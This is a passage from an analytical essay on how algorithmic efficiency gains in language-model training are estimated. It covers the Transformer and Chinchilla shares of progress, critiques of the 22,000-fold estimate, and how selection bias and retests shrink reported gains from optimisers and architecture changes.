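The gain of 2.5 is the relevant one for an intelligence explosion because it holds compute fixed. It is only a little lower because the company compares each year's algorithms with the previous year's. For example, if mixture-of-experts was already in use in 2025, both the old and the new algorithms include it. Its advantage over dense models may keep growing as training runs get larger, but this comparison does not count that growth as new progress, whereas comparing every model with an LSTM would.

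The measured gain therefore depends heavily on the interval between comparisons. In Davidson's example, tripling the compute raises the gain by a third. If the company kept the 2025 algorithms as its baseline while its compute grew 1,000-fold, and the gain kept rising at the same rate, the 2026 improvements would appear to give a gain of about 15 instead of 2.5.

How much the correction matters depends on how close r is to the threshold. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, which is about 24% lower for a gain of 2.5 than for 3.33, the unrounded gain in the first step. An r of 2 would fall to about 1.5, which barely changes the forecast, but an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, and the forecast would change from accelerating progress to fading progress. Davidson is also guessing at how companies calculate their gains, and asks them to publish both figures.

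Others think scale matters more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from scaling up a handful of changes, and Davidson cites it among the works he is answering. Forethought used the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which had higher figures than the current one, to calculate that with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have grown 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months rather than every 7. Most of that 155-fold gain came from the Transformer alone.

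This calculation uses a fixed old baseline, which Davidson believes companies avoid, so the two estimates are compatible, but they lead to different views of how useful the historical record is. Forethought thinks scale-dependence could make an intelligence explosion less likely, because past progress at fixed compute was slower than people believed, or more likely, because each new level of compute may open up methods that were useless before. People who replied to MIT FutureTech's post are divided in the same way. One concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely or would be slow, while another points out that if two changes produced 91% of past gains, nobody can predict what a third would do.

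Davidson's correction covers the value of a method that researchers have already found, not the difficulty of finding it. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a discussion between Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, discusses this difficulty for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method could even make small models worse and large ones better, so researchers who ran only small experiments would reject it. Growing compute has made such discoveries easier. Forethought argues that at the scale of 2026, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by too much for anyone to overlook.

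## How much of total progress a few innovations explain

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could reconstruct between 2012 and 2023 to two changes: switching from LSTMs to Transformers and better balancing model size with the amount of training text. To judge that percentage, a reader needs an estimate of total progress and a rule for dividing it among innovations.

### Two ways to estimate the total

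Nobody has trained models with each year's best methods on the same amounts of compute, so researchers estimate total progress from models that already exist. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho writes that they need to know each model's training compute, performance and release date. Developers often keep training compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful for long because models soon reach the top score.

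One method fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. A simple version is:

score = k × log₁₀(compute) + b

Here k is the number of points gained from ten times the compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Suppose k is 10 and b rises by 5 points a year. The compute needed for a given score then falls each year by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If k is actually 5, the same rise in b cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 each year. Ho and colleagues used this equation in a 2025 paper, but they estimated k from only 12 models, spanning three generations of Meta's Llama family.

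The other method is to fix a score and find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A line through these models shows how quickly the required compute falls. This avoids assumptions about how scores rise with compute, but each line may have only a handful of points. Some lines have implied progress of 30,000 times a year, which Ho considers an obvious outlier.

The second method measures how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability. That may be easier than advancing the frontier, because they know the target is reachable and can train on a stronger model's answers. Forecasts based on effective compute depend instead on how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match the best new models. Observing this would require training a model with the old methods at enormous scale.

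### The 22,000-fold estimate

In 2024 Ho and colleagues applied the first method to hundreds of language models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year, and that models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that training compute grew by seven orders of magnitude over about the same period, compared with a little over four for efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, better methods therefore accounted for somewhat less than 40% of the growth in effective compute.

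In the statistical model, all developers had equally good methods and data at any given date. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false, and Whitfill argued in 2025 that it could make the estimate much too high or too low.

The direction of the error depends on whether the developers using the most compute have better or worse methods than the others. In the earlier example, ten times the compute adds 10 points, better methods add 5 points a year, and progress is 3.2-fold a year. If the developers using the most compute tend to have worse methods, a model with ten times the compute may score only 7 points higher in the data. Using 7 for k gives an estimate of 10^(5/7), or 5.2-fold a year. If they have better methods and the difference is 13 points, the estimate is 2.4-fold a year.

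Gundlach and colleagues write that Whitfill's correction may reduce estimated progress about tenfold, while Ho writes in an Epoch AI essay that it makes the growth rate up to nine times slower. A tenfold reduction in the total would leave a 2,200-fold gain, or about 2.2-fold a year. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would leave a total gain of only about threefold, or 12% a year. The second result is hard to believe, since a Transformer needed 29 times less compute than an LSTM even in small experiments.

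### Faster estimates for recent models

In December 2025 the researcher Aaron Scher applied the second method to models released between 2023 and 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of 12 score levels, he fitted a line through the models that set a record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median rate of decline in the compute needed was 16-fold a year. His average, weighted toward the levels he trusted most, was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. The rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

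A critic objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a score, the next ordinary model looks like a breakthrough. Scher acknowledged that this happened when Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 about a week later with far less compute, since methods had not become ten times as efficient in that week. But when he removed both models, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

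The critic's other objections are stronger. Newer models are more likely to have trained on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, and reasoning models use more compute when they answer. Scher's own check shows the second effect. A Qwen3 model beat a Qwen2.5 model that was seven and a half months older, with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens.

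The method is also sensitive to errors in the compute data. It keeps only the lowest figure at each level, so an underestimate for a single model can set the record. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year, mostly because of a couple of wrong entries. After considering other evidence as well, he settled on 20-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

Ho and colleagues used nearly the same method in an appendix to their 2025 paper. The slopes of their lines ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10, and they considered the method quite unreliable.

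| Estimate | Performance measure | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss | 2.8 times |
| The same, with the total cut tenfold | loss | 2.2 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, appendix | benchmarks | about 10 times (2 to 400) |
| Scher, lines alone | benchmarks | 16 to 60 times |
| Scher, overall judgement | benchmarks | 20 times (2 to 200) |
| Ho, best guess | all training, including post-training | 10 times (2 to 50) |

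The higher figures come from benchmarks and include post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out, so they do not prove that progress has accelerated. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on the MMLU exam. From this comparison, Ho derives a gain of 2 to 5 times a year, which supports a rate near the low end of these estimates.

### What OpenAI's loss record adds

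Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that loss itself has recently been falling faster. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of the models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out set of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

These figures combine better methods with larger training runs, so they are not estimates of algorithmic progress. The Chinchilla formula doesn't convert them into compute either, because its coefficients were fitted to a different body of text. If gw is right that two years of research and spare compute went into OpenAI's models all at once, a rate measured over a few months is also a poor estimate of the longer trend.

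A total based on loss would miss most of the improvement users noticed during the flat part of the curve. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining may still have become more efficient, since a later model could have matched GPT-4's loss with less compute.

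The comparison has some technical problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. The held-out set is also small. Mowshowitz mentions a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it.

### Dividing a product into shares

Efficiency gains multiply, so ordinary percentages do not show how much of the total each innovation explains. If two changes each make training ten times as efficient, together they make it 100 times as efficient. Each change's factor of 10 is a tenth of that total, but removing just one change would lower the total by 90%.

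Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2, and each change contributes 1, so each gets half of the credit. The shares are the same in any base. With base 2, the calculation counts doublings. An eightfold gain is three doublings and a twofold gain is one, so if the two multiply, they get 75% and 25% of the credit.

This gives a clear answer only if the changes do not interact. Suppose change A gives a gain of 2 alone, change B gives 3 alone, and the two together give 4 instead of 6. Whichever change comes second appears to contribute less. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each change's contribution over every possible order. Here the averaging uses logarithms:

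| Order | A multiplies efficiency by | B multiplies efficiency by | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| B first | 1.33 | 3 | 21% | 79% |
| Average (Shapley) | 1.63 | 2.45 | 35% | 65% |

The average factors, 1.63 and 2.45, multiply to 4, so the split accounts for the whole gain without counting anything twice.

A Shapley split needs a measurement for every combination of changes, so the number of measurements doubles with each added change. Two changes require four measurements, including one of the original model, and ten require 1,024. Some combinations do not exist. For example, rotary encoding gives a Transformer the position of each word, which an LSTM does not need because it processes the words in order.

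Gundlach and colleagues use a simpler rule for the smaller improvements. They measure the joint gain and divide it in proportion to the logarithms of the separate gains. In the example, this would give A 39% and B 61%, fairly close to the Shapley split. The rule affects only how credit is divided among the smaller improvements, not the 88% for the two large changes.

### The 3,360-fold reconstruction

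Gundlach and colleagues could at first explain only a small part of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain they were studying. In their small experiments, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Multiplying this by estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts models (2), better datasets (3) and better tokenizers (1.6) gives about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

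They then found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, as the last section described. They extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The total at that scale is about 3,360.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's balance | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
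| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

Very little of the last group's gain was measured directly. The total combines a measured gain of 1.33 from four later changes to the Transformer with the assumed gain of 2 from mixture-of-experts. Gundlach and colleagues left out datasets and tokenizers because they considered those estimates too uncertain.

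The two large changes are less separate than they appear in the table. The calculation starts with LSTMs that already balance model size and training text well, then introduces Transformers with Kaplan's poor balance, which the Chinchilla step corrects. If developers had balanced their Transformers well from the start, the Transformer alone would account for a gain of 1,309 and the full 88%.

The refitted Chinchilla formula also changes the shares from 72% and 16% to about 78% and 10%, because it gives a gain from rebalancing of about 2.3 for this budget. Their sum stays at 88%.

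Some of the gain from the Transformer came after researchers invented it. Based on the fitted lines, a modern Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 budgets and about 1,700 times as efficient at 2023 budgets. The extra factor of more than 20 came from using the same design in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the apparently steady algorithmic progress results from steady growth in compute.

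### How robust the 88% is

The reconstruction is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, better tokenizers, errors in the fitted exponents and a long tail of innovations they did not study may explain the gap. If other innovations account for all of it, the two large changes explain 72% of the 22,000, compared with 88% of the progress that the reconstruction covers.

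The annual rates, 2.1-fold for the reconstruction compared with 2.8-fold, cover different lengths of time, which makes the gap look wider. At 2.8-fold a year, efficiency rises 22,000-fold in about 9.6 years, while the 2.1-fold rate is calculated over 11 years. A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year.

The share depends much less on the assumptions than the total does. The table below compares the two under some alternative assumptions. The first three totals come from Gundlach and colleagues. The other totals, and all the shares except the published one, follow from their figures if everything else stays the same.

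| Assumption | Total gain | Share of the two large changes |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3,360 | 88% |
| LSTM–Transformer exponent gap 25% smaller | 485 | 85% |
| Exponent gap 25% larger | 35,860 | 91% |
| Compute saved instead of compute added | about 600 | 85% |
| Mixture-of-experts gain of 7 instead of 2 | about 11,800 | 77% |
| Data (3) and tokenizers (1.68) included | about 17,000 | 74% |

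The gain of 7 for mixture-of-experts is the higher estimate that Forethought cites for about this scale. Gundlach and colleagues also varied the unavoidable part of the loss from 1.6 to 2.2, which affected the total much less than the exponents did.

Across these alternatives, the total varies by a factor of more than 70, while the share stays between 74% and 91%. The stable share supports the modest conclusion that the Transformer and its proper scaling were the largest source of improvement in loss. Because the total varies so much, we can have little confidence in the figure of 3,360 or in its rough agreement with 22,000. If Whitfill's correction reduces the older estimate to 2,200, the reconstructed total of 3,360 is larger than the progress it is meant to explain.

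The paper's first version gave larger totals. Ho's Epoch AI essay, which used that version, extended the lines to 10^23 FLOP and got a gain of more than 20,000-fold. The current coefficients give roughly 7,000-fold at that scale, and the new version reports its total at a smaller budget, which halves that figure. The measured gaps hardly changed. The first version had the Transformer 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16, compared with 7.9 and 29 at about the same points now. Most of the revision must therefore come from extrapolating the lines beyond the data. The two large changes had a 91% share in the figures people discussed then, close to the current 88%.

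The number of innovations also depends on what counts as a single innovation. The original Transformer combined attention, which translation systems already used, with residual connections and layer normalisation, which other teams had already published. The reconstruction counts this package as one change but counts four later adjustments separately. Splitting the package would give a longer list of smaller innovations, but nobody has measured what each part contributed at 2023 budgets.

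### What the shares leave out

Both the 22,000 and the 3,360 are based on pretraining loss. Prompts, scaffolds, tools and answer selection don't change a finished model's loss, so they explain none of either total. For example, a scaffold with a CEG of 10 on a programming benchmark can't account for any of the 6.5-fold gap between the totals. A total that included these techniques would have to be measured on a benchmark, and each innovation's share would depend on which benchmark was used.

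Better data is also mostly missing from the reconstruction. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found a larger gain on benchmarks from data than from model recipes. But all seven of its recipes were Transformers, so the experiment could not measure the gain from switching to Transformers, the largest item in the reconstruction.

At Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design. Ho doubts that better data or gains that grow with scale could explain this alone, and thinks both contributed. He also notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

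An innovation that explains much of total progress may still have taken a lot of compute to develop. The original Transformer took very little, but the Chinchilla study needed more than 400 training runs. Applying either one adds no compute to a later training run, but most of their value is available only to developers with large budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from algorithms may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years. A university group training small models has therefore gained far less from the same published ideas than a company training large ones.

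Many changes that add little training compute account for small shares of total progress. Rotary encoding adds almost no training compute and gave a 1.44x gain in the small experiments. Three or four such changes in a year would matter to a company, even if they are small compared with a factor of 1,309.

### Byrnes's reading and the replies

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes further than Gundlach and colleagues. He accepts that the Transformer was very important and that the Chinchilla correction helped. He estimates that other improvements to the core learning algorithm have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or less than about 30% a year. He puts innovations that allow longer texts in a separate category and doesn't try to quantify them.

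Byrnes thinks the eight-month halving time is largely an artefact of how Ho and colleagues measured progress, because their method counts the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales as new progress every year.

Byrnes also warns against being reassured by three published rates that happen to agree. Ho and colleagues' estimate, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei of about fourfold a year, and an estimate of threefold a year based on prices all imply halving times of six to eight months. But the first concerns training loss, while the third concerns the cost of running models. Byrnes attributes the fall in that cost mostly to small models that learn from ever better large ones.

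Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure involves double counting. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys more chips and falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Engineers then restore the 60%. The company may record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while an outsider who counts the extra chips sees only growth in compute. Multiplying that gain by the growth in compute would count the same improvement twice. Byrnes adds that such optimisations are limited, since no chip can exceed 100% of its peak speed.

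Byrnes tests his account on nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. He suggests that this is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from hardware-specific optimisations and 8 from better data.

These factors multiply to exactly 600, but they are guesses, and other sets would fit as well. With these guesses, data accounts for 33% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, hardware for 28%, learning algorithms for 25% and optimisations for 14%. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so this comparison also leaves out the switch to that architecture, the largest item in the reconstruction.

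Some of the replies changed Byrnes's mind. One commenter listed the share of peak speed that large training runs had achieved, from 30% on a single chip in 2019 to between 38% and 55% in several runs since 2022. That is less than a twofold improvement, and Byrnes had attributed more than that to optimisations. He rewrote the passage and raised his earlier estimate of 3 to 5 for learning algorithms.

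The same commenter argued that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six of more than 40 innovations, and listed many from recent Chinese models, including new ways to route tokens between experts and the optimiser Muon, which by itself is perhaps worth a twofold gain. One of the paper's co-authors replied that the study covers innovations only up to the first half of 2023. That is a fair reply, but it means that the 88% does not apply to progress since then.

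The commenter's most interesting evidence was Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model. It matched the HellaSwag scores of two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with roughly a tenth of the compute, even though it followed Kaplan's poorer balance. The commenter saw this as a sign of large gains from unpublished methods. Byrnes thought better data could explain it, since Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books. In either case, the older model was more efficient, so release date alone is a poor guide to the quality of a developer's methods. This supports Whitfill's criticism of the 22,000-fold estimate.

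Another reply defended the statistical method. If later models with the same compute were no better than earlier ones, the method should in principle find no progress, because the data include models of different sizes from the same years. In practice, compute rose so closely with release date that their effects are hard to separate in the data. Byrnes answered that he was only pointing out that the result is easy to misunderstand, not accusing anyone of an error.

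Another objection is that the gains from the small changes may not be constant. Gundlach and colleagues classed them as constant after testing only models with fewer than 30 million parameters on passages of 128 tokens. They expect the benefit of rotary encoding to depend on passage length, and some methods may help only in larger models. If several of these gains also grow with compute or passage length, the share explained by the two large changes would be below 88%. The commenter who raised this objection thought the inaccuracies could be large, while Byrnes agreed that minor ones were likely.

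## How choosing winners afterwards inflates the tally

People who add up the value of small improvements usually list them after seeing which ones succeeded. This makes good ideas look more common than they were, and it makes each one look more valuable. This bias matters most for gains of 10% to 40%, the size of many changes to network design and training methods.

### Where selection enters

Selection starts when people remember some ideas and forget others. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten optimisers whose inventors reported training language models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as with AdamW, the standard choice. A history written today would certainly include Muon, but probably not FOCUS or SWAN. Even if it gave Muon's gain exactly, leaving out the others would make research on optimisers look more reliably productive than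 it was.

Publication bias inflates the tally further. Researchers seldom write up changes that made no difference, and conferences seldom accept papers about them, so published results are more favourable than the full set of experiments.

Researchers also choose the baseline for their method, and they have much less reason to tune it carefully than to tune the method itself. They often copy its settings from an earlier paper. Wen and colleagues found that many optimiser papers had copied the GPT-3 recipe, whose learning rate is far too low for a model with 100 million parameters. Correcting the learning rate alone made the baseline, AdamW, up to twice as fast. A new optimiser with a well-chosen learning rate could therefore seem to double the speed of training while being no better than AdamW.

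Finally, whoever compiles the gains chooses which ratios to report. Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest. Their summary table lists a CEG for retrieval above 43 on one dataset and lower on others, without giving the lower figures. The best figures for each of the four datasets are about 1, 1, 17 and 43. The geometric mean of these, the appropriate average for multiples, is about 5, which is roughly what Fang and colleagues measured for retrieval in their matched experiment.

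### Gains made of noise

A simple calculation shows how much selection can inflate the tally. Suppose researchers test 100 worthless changes, each with a true gain of exactly 1, and the random error in the natural logarithm of each measured gain has a standard deviation of 0.15. About two-thirds of the measured gains will lie between 0.86 and 1.16. By the Chinchilla formula, an error of 0.15 in the log gain corresponds to an error of about 0.01 in the loss of a model trained with 10^22 FLOP, which is easy to make.

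The researchers keep the five changes that did best. With normally distributed errors, the best of 100 measurements is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the true value, and the next four are not much lower.

| Rank among 100 | Standard deviations above the truth | Error in the logarithm | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 0.376 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 0.322 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.292 | 1.34 |
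| 4 | 1.80 | 0.270 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 0.254 | 1.29 |
| All five multiplied | | 1.51 | 4.5 |

The five changes appear to give gains of about 1.35 times each and 4.5 times together, although none of them has any effect. If the researchers had started with 1,000 worthless changes, the best five would appear to give a combined gain of more than 8 times. Averaging four measurements of each change would halve the measurement error and reduce the apparent combined gain from the best five of the original 100 to about 2.1 times.

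A publication threshold has a similar effect. If researchers publish only measured gains of at least 1.2, about 11 of the 100 worthless changes will pass, with an average apparent gain of 1.29. Choosing the best benchmark also inflates gains. A worthless change tested on ten benchmarks with independent errors would show a gain of about 1.26 on the best one. In practice the effect is smaller, because all ten scores come from the same trained model and their errors overlap.

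### How much of a measured gain to believe

Some real changes do help. Suppose the true effects of all changes average zero on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that most are worth between −10% and +10%. A high measurement is then due partly to a good change and partly to luck, so the true effect tends to be smaller than the measured one. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

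If true effects have a standard deviation t and measurement errors a standard deviation n, and both are normally distributed, the best estimate is:

expected true log gain = measured log gain × t² / (t² + n²)

With t = 0.1 and n = 0.15, the fraction is 0.01 / 0.0325, or about 0.31. A measured gain of 1.35 has a logarithm of 0.30. Multiplying that by 0.31 gives 0.092, which corresponds to an estimated true gain of 1.10. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. The estimate is still uncertain, with roughly a 13% chance that the change does harm. If the researchers average four runs, n falls to 0.075 and the same measured gain implies a true gain of about 1.21.

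The calculation also bears on whether such improvements take little compute to find. With these figures, the best five of 100 changes would together appear to be equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 6.2, while their expected true gain is a factor of about 1.75. At that true gain, applying them would save 43% of the compute for a training run. If each of the 100 tests took 1% of that compute, the search would use as much as a whole run, and the developer would have to apply the changes to three runs to save more compute than the search used. Counting only the five successful tests would understate the search's compute as 5% of a run.

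Shrinkage depends on the assumed spread of true effects, and a normal curve gives almost no probability to a rare, very large improvement. The same formula would shrink the modern Transformer's 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM to 1.9-fold, which is implausibly low because errors of 0.15 would almost never produce a gain of that size by chance. Hindsight selection is therefore a weak objection to the Transformer's gain, though a serious one to long lists of small gains.

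### Retests of network designs

Researchers have checked published gains by rerunning the experiments under equal conditions. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested the LSTM against two newer designs that had beaten it, the recurrent highway network and a network cell found by computer search. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, dropout and other settings for all three. The table gives their perplexities (lower is better) on a small collection of newspaper text. All the models have 24 to 28 million parameters.

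| Design | Earlier published result | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Cell found by computer search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Tuning improved all three designs but helped the LSTM most, and the LSTM, the oldest of the three, came out ahead. Melis and colleagues suspect that the inventors of the highway network had already tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM. The LSTM also did best on a set of Wikipedia articles, but the three designs were nearly equal on a third dataset. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently found that a plain LSTM could beat more complex designs.

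Melis and colleagues also measured the winner's curse in their own results. They retrained their best models with new random seeds, which change the starting parameters. The original runs had scored about one standard deviation better on the tuning text than the average rerun. That error is modest for a search that took about 1,500 trials on one of the models, presumably because settings affected the trials' results more than chance did.

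Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, put more than 40 published changes to the Transformer into one codebase. They started from a 223-million-parameter model, kept the training settings fixed, and matched either the number of parameters or operations as closely as they could. They tested each version on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

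Most of the changes did not help. Those that did were mainly small adjustments, such as the activation function SwiGLU and a simpler form of normalisation called RMSNorm, or designs that added parameters or ran more slowly. Several other successful changes, including mixture-of-experts, had been developed in the same codebase, which suggests that a gain can depend on details of the surrounding code.

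The fixed settings suited the original model, so they may have handicapped the new designs. Fedus and colleagues tested this on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They tried 25 configurations, and only two beat their first result. The best still had a loss of 2.27, compared with 2.18 for the ordinary Transformer. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

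Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer changes on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Each version trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings, and its score was its average over 12 benchmarks. The scores from three runs of the unmodified model had a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Six changes raised the score by more than two standard deviations, six lowered it by more than two, and seven made no clear difference.

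With 19 comparisons, at least one improvement is likely to appear successful by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. Two improvements passed. Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalisation, gained 0.7. In models with 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm broke down in all three training attempts.

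These results are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. Chance alone would produce about one false alarm among 19 changes, but the researchers found 12 clear differences. All seven promising changes that finished training at the larger size also stayed ahead of the unmodified model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They were all compared with a single baseline run, so an unusually weak result from that run would have made all seven look better than they were. Chance would rarely weaken the baseline that much if the noise is similar at both sizes.

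The changes' ranking was much less stable. Softpick ranked first among those seven at 1.2 billion parameters but sixth at 3 billion. The change that ranked first at 3 billion combined two standard components and had shown no clear gain at 1.2 billion. Small experiments therefore seem better for finding changes that help than for finding the one that helps most.

### Retests of training methods

The learning-rate schedule can also distort comparisons of training speed. Suppose a new method completes 100,000 steps in 20 hours and the baseline takes 24. If the researchers compare the two after 20 hours, the new method has finished its schedule, while the baseline's learning rate is still too high for it to reach its best result. A baseline with a schedule planned for 20 hours might have done just as well.

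In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) avoided this by giving every method a fixed time budget and fitting the schedule to it. They tested six techniques on two language models, BERT and T5, with budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on a single chip. The techniques changed the depth of the network during training, chose which examples to learn from, or used a new optimiser. After 24 hours, none clearly improved performance on later tasks.

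Layer stacking, which trains a shallow network first and then copies its layers to make a deeper one, did help when training was short. With a 6-hour budget, it raised T5's score from 34.2 to 38.9. With 24 hours, it again scored 38.9, but the baseline reached 39.5. The early gain was real, but it disappeared with longer training. Kaddour and colleagues used budgets far too small to establish what would happen in a commercial training run.

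Wen and colleagues ran a larger comparison of AdamW with ten other optimisers, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. At the smaller sizes they adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change helped. They fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of training text and used it to calculate how much text AdamW would need to match each competitor. For a model of fixed size, the ratio of that amount to the text the competitor used is a compute-equivalent gain.

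| Optimiser | Speed-up its inventors or early users reported | Speed-up after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 for small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 for small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
| MARS | 2 | below 1.2 on average for its class |
| Sophia | 2 | no significant speed-up below 0.5 billion parameters |

No optimiser exceeded a ratio of 1.4. These ratios leave out the extra computation that optimisers such as Muon do at each step, which good programming can keep below 10%. An overhead near that limit would cancel almost all of the gain at 1.2 billion parameters. Models of that size trained with AdamW and Muon had average benchmark scores of 67.2 and 67.0. Extrapolating the fitted curves to 7 billion parameters puts AdamW slightly ahead.

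Later results are mixed on whether the gain shrinks. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) modified Muon to keep the overall size of each weight matrix constant. This version was 20–30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon, and its advantage grew with longer training. The modification helped much less on the nanoGPT speedrun's optimiser track, where both versions of Muon reached almost the same loss after 3,325 steps.

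*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that ordinary Muon needs 1.55 times less compute than AdamW and that a new variant needs 2.01 times less. The scaling lines for all three optimisers are nearly parallel, which suggests a constant gain. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) also argues that such gains can persist if developers correctly transfer settings from small models to large ones. Much of this evidence comes from people proposing their own methods, and earlier estimates made in that situation proved too high.

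The answer also depends on what researchers measure. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data. When the researchers compared the two by training time, AdamW led on language and Muon led on images. Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time, but this was an unoptimised version on small models. It seems safe to conclude that models learn more from the same text with Muon than with AdamW, but it is much less certain whether that is worth 10% or 50% at the scale of current models.

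A retest of a data technique shows how changing a single setting can make a gain disappear. Some researchers train a model on artificial patterns before training it on ordinary text, hoping that it will learn useful habits. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment that used patterns from simulated grids of cells and confirmed a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then gave the model's token representations much smaller random starting values. This improved both methods, but it helped the baseline enough to close the gap.

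Stern and colleagues also compared using extra compute for the artificial patterns with taking that compute from a fixed budget. With extra compute, the technique still helped models trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but the advantage disappeared by 1 billion. With a fixed budget, training only on ordinary text did at least as well in validation loss at every scale they tried. Even repeating the same 100 million tokens was better than using part of the budget on artificial patterns.

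### Reasons the record may be too low

Selection can also hide good ideas. Companies have little reason to publish their most valuable methods, so a list compiled from papers may leave out large gains. Gopher's unexpectedly good results, discussed in the last section, may be an example. Companies also keep their failures private. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

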